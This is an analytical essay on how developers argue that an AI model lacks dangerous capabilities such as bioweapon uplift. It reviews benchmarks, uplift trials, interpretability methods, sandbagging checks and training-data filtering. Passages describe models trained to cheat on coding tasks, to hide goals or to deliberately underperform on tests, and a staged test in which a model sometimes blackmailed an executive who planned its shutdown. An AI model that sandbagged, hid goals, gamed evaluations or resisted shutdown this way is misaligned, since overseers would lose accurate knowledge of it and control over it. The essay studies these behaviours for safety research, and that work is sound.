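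Forecasters plot recall scores against training compute and find the model far below the dangerous level. Troubleshooting ability might scale differently with compute, but nobody has plotted it. Finally, engineers argue that the model is too small to store so many facts and has no search tool to look them up. That may be true, but when the model is troubleshooting, the user supplies the facts.

All five lines of evidence indicate that the model lacks the capability, and each is correct about what it measured. This makes the error harder to fix than the noisy probe or the badly written test question, because better methods would only increase confidence that the model lacks recall. None of the five would give a warning about a model that knows few facts but troubleshoots well.

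The example is artificial, but biosecurity researchers do treat these skills as separate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that evaluators measure the acquisition of information, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure one by one. Current evidence often covers only part of that list. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either the company's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Graders checked the written protocols for 14 elements that success in a laboratory would require. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but noted that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. It also acknowledges that the trial did not capture troubleshooting,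 hands-on skill or access to materials, so the result is about written plans.

Naming the right skill is not enough either, because two tests of it can give conflicting results. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. On 108 open-ended questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. A developer who set the threshold at human performance would conclude from the first test that the models have the skill and from the second that they lack it.

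Coarse evidence depends less on the definition. A filter that removed all of biology would also have removed the cell-culture forums, and a model as weak as GPT-2 would fail at both troubleshooting and recall. But a model that knows no biology is of little use to biologists. The more narrowly a developer targets the dangerous material to keep the model useful, the more the developer relies on having described the danger correctly.

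### Test scores and laboratory results

Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The review excluded tests that companies released without formal peer review, so it does not show how good developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations are.

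When a test doesn't match the capability it is meant to measure, its scores can be too high or too low. Bean and colleagues point out that calculator-free exams use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers, and it overstates the model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks demand answers in a strict format, and a model may fail because it gets the format wrong. In an ordinary benchmark that lowers the score by a few points, but in an inability case it gives false reassurance that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

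Biology allows an unusually direct comparison between written tests and practical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, either with the leading models of mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which the best model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions.

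Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested models of the same generation in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

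| Measure | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, mean score (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, mean score (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Core laboratory sequence, forecast by experts (Hong and colleagues) | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core laboratory sequence, completed (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture alone, completed (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |

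Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 who also had the models. Anyone who had judged these models by their virology scores would have expected them to help novices far more in the laboratory, so proxies can overstate danger as well as understate it.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual technique better by watching it. Zhang and colleagues report a result that fits this account. On a long virology design task, everyone received the key published paper, and novices with models did no better than those without.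 Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it, although part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to help, which also affected the task.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished the core sequence that the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, or roughly 17%. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against treating its results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's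 skill at using them will improve.

For an inability claim, a proxy that overstates danger is safer than one that understates it. If a proxy exaggerates what a model can do in the world, a model that fails it is probably harmless, and the error leads only to unneeded safeguards on harmless models that pass. But the trial compared models that did well on the written tests, so it does not show that a model that fails them is harmless. Such a model might still offer help that the tests never measured.

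### Anchoring the threshold outside benchmarks

A developer could reply that thresholds don't have to rest on benchmarks, because uplift trials, records of real incidents and expert judgment can all provide evidence of danger without a model's test score. If the developer uses one of these to set the threshold, an error in the benchmark won't necessarily carry over to the probe, the filter or the trend.

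Uplift trials ground the definition most directly because they measure what a person and a model achieve together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that they increasingly inform deployment decisions. They replace an assumption about task relevance with a measurement, at least for the tasks they include. Someone still has to choose the tasks, the participants, the baseline and the size of effect that matters. Reflection compared its model with a rival model, Hong and colleagues compared theirs with the internet, and Anthropic's 2025 threshold referred to the internet as it was in 2023. A model could offer no uplift over a rival model and a good deal over the 2023 internet.

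Whether a model seems dangerous can depend heavily on the criterion, as the Amazon study shows. Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to write attack plans with a model or with ordinary web search, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The specialists sometimes rated plans written with the model as equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift over public tools only for radiological weapons. The model therefore looks dangerous in several areas if the threshold is expert-level instruction, but in only one if it is material uplift. The specialists also judged only written plans, so their estimates of success involve some of the same guesswork as estimates based on a benchmark.

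Suppose a model has the dangerous capability, and there is a 10% chance that the definition omits the skill that makes it dangerous. If every line of evidence shares that definition and fails with it, the chance that they all miss the capability is at least 10%. A trial could reveal the omission. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence. A trial with that chance of revealing the omission would lower the minimum to 6.4%, and one with a 90% chance would lower it to 1%. Both figures are rough and assume that the trial's tasks involve the missing skill, which they may not if the same threat model determined which tasks to include.

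An advantage of incident data is that nobody has to write a test beforehand. The Hugging Face incident revealed a capability in OpenAI's models regardless of how anyone had defined the cyber threshold. But incidents can only show that a capability is present. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that the models are too weak, that safeguards worked, or that nobody capable of it tried. Waiting for such data is also unacceptable for the gravest harms.

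Expert judgment is easier to obtain but less independent. Anthropic chose its 2025 thresholds partly on the advice of domain experts and forecasters, so asking similar people whether the thresholds are sound would draw on many of the same beliefs. Experts also predicted poorly in the laboratory trial. They forecast that model access would more than double completion of the core sequence. Expert consultation and pilot testing had also suggested that the protocols would be easier for novices than they were. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Experts can therefore be wrong about where the bottleneck is, which is the mistake in the troubleshooting example.

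Outside anchors reduce the evidence's dependence on benchmark scores more than its dependence on the threat model. They also create a new shared assumption. If a developer uses one trial to decide what to test, label, filter and plot, an error in that trial affects all four decisions. The developer can reduce this risk by anchoring different lines of evidence to different trials.

If a trial reveals a mistake, some evidence is easier to repair than the rest. Evaluators can write new tasks, and forecasters can plot a new score if they still have the older models to run it on. Researchers can relabel their examples and train a new probe on the finished model. A data filter is much harder to correct, because the developer chose it before training and would have to retrain the model.

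## Interpretability: looking inside a model for a missing capability

Anyone with a language model's weights can record every number the model computes while answering. The weights also determine everything the model can do without further training, so fully understanding them would show whether it has a dangerous skill, even if evaluators had prompted it badly. Current interpretability methods give only a partial understanding of large models, and most are better at finding a mechanism than at showing that a model lacks one.

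### Activations, probes, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through layers that each add to the numbers. The numbers at each stage are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every input, so they may show no sign of a skill the model doesn't need for that prompt.

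A probe scores a model's activations for one property by computing a weighted sum of them and converting the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the probe to labeled examples, such as prompts with and without a request for help with a pathogen. A low score means the pattern the probe learned is absent on this input, but the model may represent the property in some other pattern. A high score can also mislead, since a model may detect that a question is about pathogens without being able to answer it.

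A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in activations from a large body of text and learns to rewrite each list of activations, h, as a combination of features from a much bigger dictionary:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁), and h ≈ W₂f + b₂.

Here f records how active each feature is, φ is a simple function that sets weak signals to zero, and the other terms are learned in training. A penalty during training keeps all but a few features inactive on any given input. Researchers, or another language model, then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. This produces a dictionary of named features and, for any new input, a short list of the active ones. If the dictionary has no feature for a dangerous skill, the model may lack the skill. But the autoencoder may also have missed the feature or split it into several, or someone may have misnamed it.

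Circuit analysis starts from a task the model can do. Researchers switch off parts of the network, or swap in activations from a different input, and see how the answer changes. They use the results to diagram the parts that do the task and the connections between them. If the model fails the task, there is little to trace, so the method is hard to apply to a missing capability. It is also hard to apply to large models. Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for tracing circuits in the actual model do not yet work on frontier models. Researchers instead replace the dense parts of the network with sparse approximations, such as autoencoders, and trace circuits through those. Anything the approximation leaves out will also be missing from the circuit.

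### What an empty search proves

Researchers can show that a model has a mechanism for recognizing software flaws by finding it and checking that the model stops finding flaws when they switch it off. They can do this without examining the rest of the network. Failing to find such a mechanism shows that the model lacks one only if their method would have found it.

For that to hold, the method has to cover the part of the computation where the mechanism would be. Researchers also need to know what the mechanism looks like, or they could miss it even while looking at it. Finally, they need the method's detection rate, which is how often it finds the mechanism in models known to have the capability. Suppose a dangerous model's mechanism has an 80% chance of being in the part they cover and, if it is, an 80% chance of resembling what they are looking for. If the method then flags it 90% of the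 time, the overall chance of detection is 58%. Starting from the 20% prior probability used earlier, and assuming no false alarms, an empty search lowers the probability that the model has the capability to 9.6%. That is some reassurance, but far less than from a leg with a 10% miss rate, which would lower the probability to 2.4%.

To learn what a mechanism looks like and to measure the detection rate, researchers need models that have the skill, which they usually identify through capability evaluations. In the earlier example of a threshold based on recall instead of troubleshooting, validation would show only that the detector finds recall. Interpretability evidence produced this way shares the evaluations' assumptions about task coverage and task relevance.

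Interpretability could avoid part of the elicitation problem. A model might represent the solution to a problem internally but answer badly because of a poor prompt, and a detector developed on well-elicited models might catch this. But a probe fitted to one model generally does not work on another, because separate training runs arrange a network's internals differently. Researchers have to refit the probe to the model under test, which requires new labels.

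Researchers can label models without testing them if they train the property into some of them, because they then know from the training record which models should have it. Anthropic uses this approach in a hypothetical safety case against sabotage by a model. In it, developers run sparse autoencoders on every layer and select features related to deception and harmful plans. They validate the search on three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and it succeeds on all three. Three successes out of three show only that the detection rate is at least 37%, at 95% confidence. At a 37% detection rate, finding nothing would lower a 20% prior probability that a model has the property only to 13.6%. To show a rate of at least 90%, researchers would need 29 successes on 29 separate models.

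The sketch also includes a game in which one team builds misaligned models and another tries to catch them, and repeated rounds would add to the count. But Anthropic warns that a small set of artificial models may not resemble misalignment that arises on its own. Likewise, a skill that researchers plant may be represented in the network differently from one the model learned during ordinary training.

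To establish coverage, Anthropic suggests measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behavior in a model and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. Developers would then train the autoencoder on enough data to learn the features behind any such behavior. This is the right kind of argument because it would give a reason to think the autoencoder has missed nothing important. Anthropic concedes that this might take an unreasonable number of examples or features, and it does not think any of its sketches fully succeeds. Even if a developer correctly found that a capability was absent, the finding would apply only to the model's present weights, and fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a developer has trained a model to forget.

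### How much sparse autoencoders miss

Sparse autoencoders are the obvious tool for an open-ended search because researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in them, and in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt.

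The team trained detectors of harmful prompts on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. They used 4,046 labeled prompts for training and 3,850 prompts from other datasets for testing. Some of the test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the test set, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features fitted those examples but did worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

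The model's activations contained nearly perfect information about harmful intent, but no single feature in the original dictionary captured it well. An auditor who searched that dictionary and found no good match could have wrongly concluded that the model could not recognize harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that the autoencoder failed to learn the concept or that the model doesn't treat harmful intent as a single concept. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders give a complete description of a model. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that generalize better than ordinary probes. This is a fair objection to the comparison between detectors, but it has less force against another of the team's results. When they trained an ordinary probe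 on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

Autoencoders could still be worth adding if they made different mistakes from simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this by combining the two. Autoencoder-based probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but the researchers could not build a combination including them that consistently beat combinations of simpler methods alone. This result is consistent with autoencoder-based probes rarely succeeding where all the simpler ones fail.

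It is hard to measure what share of a language model's features a sparse autoencoder finds, because no one has a list of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. The figure may not carry over to real language models, but a developer who treats a failure to find features for a capability as evidence that the model lacks it would need some reason to think that autoencoders find a much larger share there.

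Even when the dictionary contains the right feature, a small change of wording can keep it from showing up. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after they reworded a sentence. At the layer where the features changed most, roughly eight or nine of the 20 remained in GPT-2's autoencoder after a synonym replaced one word, and about two remained after a full paraphrase. For Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the figures at its most affected layer were about 15 and 10. In one example, a synonym replacement changed the main features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen to features about workplace culture, so an auditor who read only the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

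Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its own prediction of the next word for 21% of the synonym replacements, so its features ought to change in some of those cases. To separate the model's instability from the autoencoder's, Ladner and Althoff calculated guaranteed limits on how far the autoencoder's output could drift from the activations it was meant to reproduce. The mismatch grew so large in later layers that they doubt the features there still have a meaningful interpretation. A special training method reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove survival under any combination of synonyms for only two or three of the top 20 features.

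*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar guarantees for attention, the operation by which a model moves information from one token to another. Both methods certify what happens under limited changes to a known input, but a guarantee that a model lacks a capability would have to cover every prompt an attacker could write.

### Proofs about small models

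A proof could cover all of those prompts at once. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of a model's internals to prove that its average score over a whole set of inputs is at least some number b. The simplest way to prove this is to run the model on every input, which is exact but far too slow for anything large. Researchers who know how the model works can check far fewer cases.

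Gross and colleagues trained 151 small models to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and, from the dimensions they give, about 8,300 parameters. They worked out the algorithm by inspecting the weights. Each model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. They used this understanding to devise 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy. The models' true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

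| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into three separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The algorithm inside those paths as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Two of the other short proofs gave a lower bound on accuracy of less than 0.001%, which is too low to be useful. The bounds were this low because the researchers could not explain some small parts of the network. A proof has to assume that the errors from these parts combine in the worst possible way, and this worst-case error grows quickly from one component to the next even when the actual errors are tiny.

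These are minimum scores, and an inability claim needs a maximum. But the method works with any scoring rule, so researchers could award a point for each failure. A proof that the model fails at least 99% of the time is also a proof that it succeeds at most 1% of the time. Such a proof would come closer to a complete argument for inability than anything other interpretability methods provide. It would not depend on evaluators finding the right prompt, as long as the set of inputs included it. Every unexplained part of the network would also count against the claim, so a poor understanding of the model would make the proof unconvincing rather than falsely reassuring.

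A proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability would need an exact definition of failure. Such a definition is easy to write for a task like picking the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to write one for helping a novice rescue a stalled virus culture. A proof about the model's average performance can also miss the danger, because an attacker will look for the 1% of prompts that work. The proof no longer applies if somebody fine-tunes the model.

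Researchers have since extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to models that do clock arithmetic, focusing on their MLP layers, which process each token separately and which Gross and colleagues' models lacked. In the clock-arithmetic models, the MLP layer approximated an integral. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on a more abstract kind of multiplication, such as combining two reorderings of a list. For a substantial fraction of those networks, the proven accuracy was close to their actual accuracy.

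In all this work, people wrote the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reads many layers at once. The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but none for the whole model. The crosscoder's reconstruction preserved more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's. The story model is about 4,000 times larger than those Gross and colleagues studied, and a trillion-parameter model would be another 30,000 times larger.

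### Words the model is disposed to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that works on much larger models and needs no labeled examples of a skill. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, either next or at some later point. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's later output, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J, so that

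readout = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where h is the activations, norm rescales them, W is the model's own table for converting activations into words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

The researchers tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model read the raw sequence of a protein, the list included the protein's biological function, which appeared nowhere in the text. When it read code with an unmentioned bug, the list included "ERROR". Both results are good examples of evidence that a model has a capability. If the list included a toxin's function when the model had read only its sequence, a biosecurity team would have reason to suspect a capability that nobody had asked about.

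A blank readout proves much less, because the researchers' own experiments show that the lens can miss information the model uses. In one, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens at several points in the same passage.

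The patterns that the lens detects never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test what the rest of the network can do alone, the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A blank readout might therefore be some evidence that a model isn't reasoning through a dangerous problem in several steps, but not that it lacks the relevant facts or a well-practiced skill. Evaluators often test knowledge of pathogens with multiple-choice questions, a format the model could still handle without these patterns.

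The lens also has technical limitations. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many scientific terms, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

Researchers validated the lens on two models with planted misbehavior. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", but it showed no sign of the problem on prompts unrelated to code. The other model had a hidden goal of pleasing the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions. An older method, the logit lens, showed neither word at the same positions, so a team using only that method would have found nothing. Two detections out of two are compatible with a true detection rate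 as low as 22%. Both models also had hidden aims, so the results provide little evidence about how well the lens detects skills.

### Checking for deliberate failure

Evaluators can also use a model's internals to check whether it failed a test on purpose. If it did, its score is weak evidence of its ability. This check supports the assumption of sufficient elicitation, which the behavioral evidence already depends on. It is not a separate line of evidence, because a model that tries its best on the wrong test will pass the check and may still be dangerous.

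Suppose evaluations miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time, and sandbagging accounts for 4 of those 10 points. A check that catches three-quarters of the sandbagging would reduce the miss rate to 7%. Even a perfect check would only reduce it to 6%, because it would not correct mistakes about which skills to test or where to set the pass mark.

A sign that the model recognizes a test is a useful warning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that interpretability might reveal whether a model is trying to tell staged scenarios from real opportunities. Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this kind with the Jacobian lens when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything, and it never blackmailed the executive. When the researchers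 suppressed the patterns linked to those words, it sometimes did. The experiment tested behavior, but evaluators could suppress such patterns during a capability test and see whether the score rises.

Anthropic proposes a similar comparison in its safety case sketch. Developers would run the same evaluation twice, adjusting the model's features related to truth and belief so that it treats one run as a test and the other as real, unmonitored use. If the model scores no higher when it treats the evaluation as real use, recognizing a test probably doesn't make it hold back. This works only if the developers have found features that match the model's beliefs closely enough. The adjustment may also make the activations so unusual that the model behaves oddly for reasons unrelated to whether it believes it is being tested.

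Other methods look for hidden behavior without a prior description of it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a publicly available model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The public model learns how the suspect model processes ordinary text but not behavior that such text never triggers, so a large difference may indicate hidden behavior. They report that the method reliably reveals hidden behavior, a category in which they include sandbagging, across models that they and others had built. An attempt to evade the method also suppressed the hidden behavior.

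*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can also reveal hidden behavior. Auditors don't need to know what triggers the behavior, and the examples don't have to resemble it closely. The researchers obtained these results in controlled settings and have not yet compared the method with other auditing techniques.

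Neither method needs a list of suspicious behaviors, which is an advantage over a probe. But a clean result is weak evidence unless evaluators know the method's detection rate, and so far that rate has mostly been measured on models in which someone planted the behavior. If either method finds sandbagging, evaluators learn that the test result is unreliable, but they still have to find out what the model can do.

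### Capabilities nobody thought to test

Evaluators can test only the skills they have thought of. Optimists about interpretability hope that unsupervised methods, which need no labels, will reveal skills that evaluators missed. An autoencoder builds its dictionary without a list of the skills that worry biosecurity experts, and the Jacobian lens can produce any word in the model's vocabulary. If one of these methods revealed an unexpected ability to diagnose failed experiments, researchers could correct a mistake in the threat model that the evaluations, the data filter and the scaling forecasts might all share.

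Some evidence suggests that autoencoders can reveal things their users didn't expect. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking punctuation. They corrected the data, but think simpler methods could have found the same flaw. They have moved most of their effort elsewhere, though they still consider autoencoders promising for exploration.

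Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He also doubts that an exhaustive, highly accurate account of a model, which some researchers had hoped for under the name "enumerative safety", would be much more valuable than approximate methods. He may well be right when the goal is to debug a model or catch a surprise, since an approximate method that finds a dangerous skill is enough to refute a claim that the model lacks it. But a search that finds nothing supports that claim only if the method is close to exhaustive, because the skill could be in whatever the method left out.

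A reviewer also has to recognize which features point to a dangerous capability. A dictionary may contain many thousands of features, and one labeled "cell culture problems" looks harmless to a reviewer searching for pathogens. The feature also wouldn't show how well the model solves those problems. An unsupervised method could therefore add a skill to the evaluators' list, but they would still have to test how good the model is at it.

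Blind trials could measure how often such a method works. One team would train an unusual skill into some models and not others, and a second team would search for the skill without knowing what it was. If the method found one in five such skills, and there were a 10% chance that the threat model omits the skill that makes a model dangerous, the search would reduce the chance of missing that skill to 8%. Evidence that relies on the same threat model would not provide even this modest reduction.

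Marks and his colleagues ran a contest of roughly this kind, in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Marks reports that searching the model's training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders. He concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had thought.

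## Training-data filtering: how it works and what it removes

Training data is easier to read than a network's activations, and a developer can change it before training begins. Filtering out dangerous material also helps explain why the model should lack the capability, which a failed test does not. But the developer still has to know whether the filter worked, and so far researchers have checked by testing the filtered models.

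### From a blocklist to a trained model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text related to biological weapons and trained models from scratch to measure its effects. Several companies have said they filter the training data of their most capable models, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

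The filter targets "proxy knowledge", facts about biology that are relevant to weapons but safe enough to study openly. A public benchmark, WMDP-Bio, tests this knowledge with multiple-choice questions and comes with 24,453 related documents. The filtering and training took three steps.

1. A language model extracted key terms from the benchmark's documents to make a blocklist, and a program searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to raise a flag and went straight into the training set.
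2. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the flagged ones and estimated how likely each was to contain proxy knowledge. The filter dropped those above a set threshold and kept the rest, such as a harmless article that happens to mention pathogens.
3. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of the remaining text, and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text.

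The classifier reduces the number of documents the filter removes. The strongest version of the filter left out the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training set. A weaker version used the classifier only in a final phase of training on higher-quality text, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running both stages of the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

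The researchers had to revise the benchmark before it could measure the effect of filtering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, and their models reached only about 50% after training. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. Models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general knowledge.

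O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models the abstract of a paper that contained each answer. The filtered models did well on these questions, much better than when they had to rely on memory, so the filter had removed facts from memory but left the ability to use facts that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is a fair reply for simple facts, but it is less reassuring for troubleshooting, where the user already has the protocol and needs help reasoning about it.

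### Small and large effects

Anthropic tried a similar filter on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a medium-sized model's accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over chance. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The filter is useful as a safeguard, but the result is weak evidence of inability because the filtered model kept two-thirds of an advantage that was already small.

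Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents with which to compare classifiers, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written criteria for harmfulness, sorted these artificial documents best. But when the researchers used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the harmful questions. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real training documents.

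All these filters remove whole documents, so they either keep a dangerous paragraph in a harmless article or lose the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology. In the stronger of two versions, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder and never trained the model to predict the placeholder.

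They expressed the result as a compute slowdown. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the tokens. Because loss falls predictably with more training computation, researchers can work out how little computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. Still, the filtered model scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

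The slowdown grew with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in its prompt.

Rathi and Radford used about 600 features from a sparse autoencoder to label which tokens were medical, then trained a small classifier on those labels. If a developer copied this method and an auditor later checked the model with a similar autoencoder, two parts of the safety case would rely on the same assumption, that the autoencoder has a feature for the dangerous skill. If it had none, the filter could leave text about the skill in the training data, and the auditor could miss the skill in the model. A developer could avoid this overlap by using labels from a language model that reads whole sentences or documents, which gave Rathi and Radford almost equally good results.

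A high probe score is not evidence that a model has a skill. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a probe could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one, although the filtered model could barely answer medical questions. They think the filtered model had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

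A filtered model has one fixed gap in its knowledge, so a company that wants to offer virologists a fuller version has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces a cheaper method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. During training, virology text always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the shared parts of the network. Deleting the virology modules afterwards should leave a model much like one trained without the virology text.

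The compute ratio is the fraction of its training an unfiltered model had completed when it reached the same loss as the model being tested. In a test on children's stories, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 on one of the topics filtered out of its training data, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories. GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic. It also closely matched filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When the researchers withheld half of the labels, GRAM removed far more capability than filtering did, because filtering leaves unlabeled virology text in the training data.

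Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained without virology data fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. However, the researchers note that larger filtered models were still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the filtered subjects. An inability claim depends on that absolute level, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, however much better an unfiltered one would have been.

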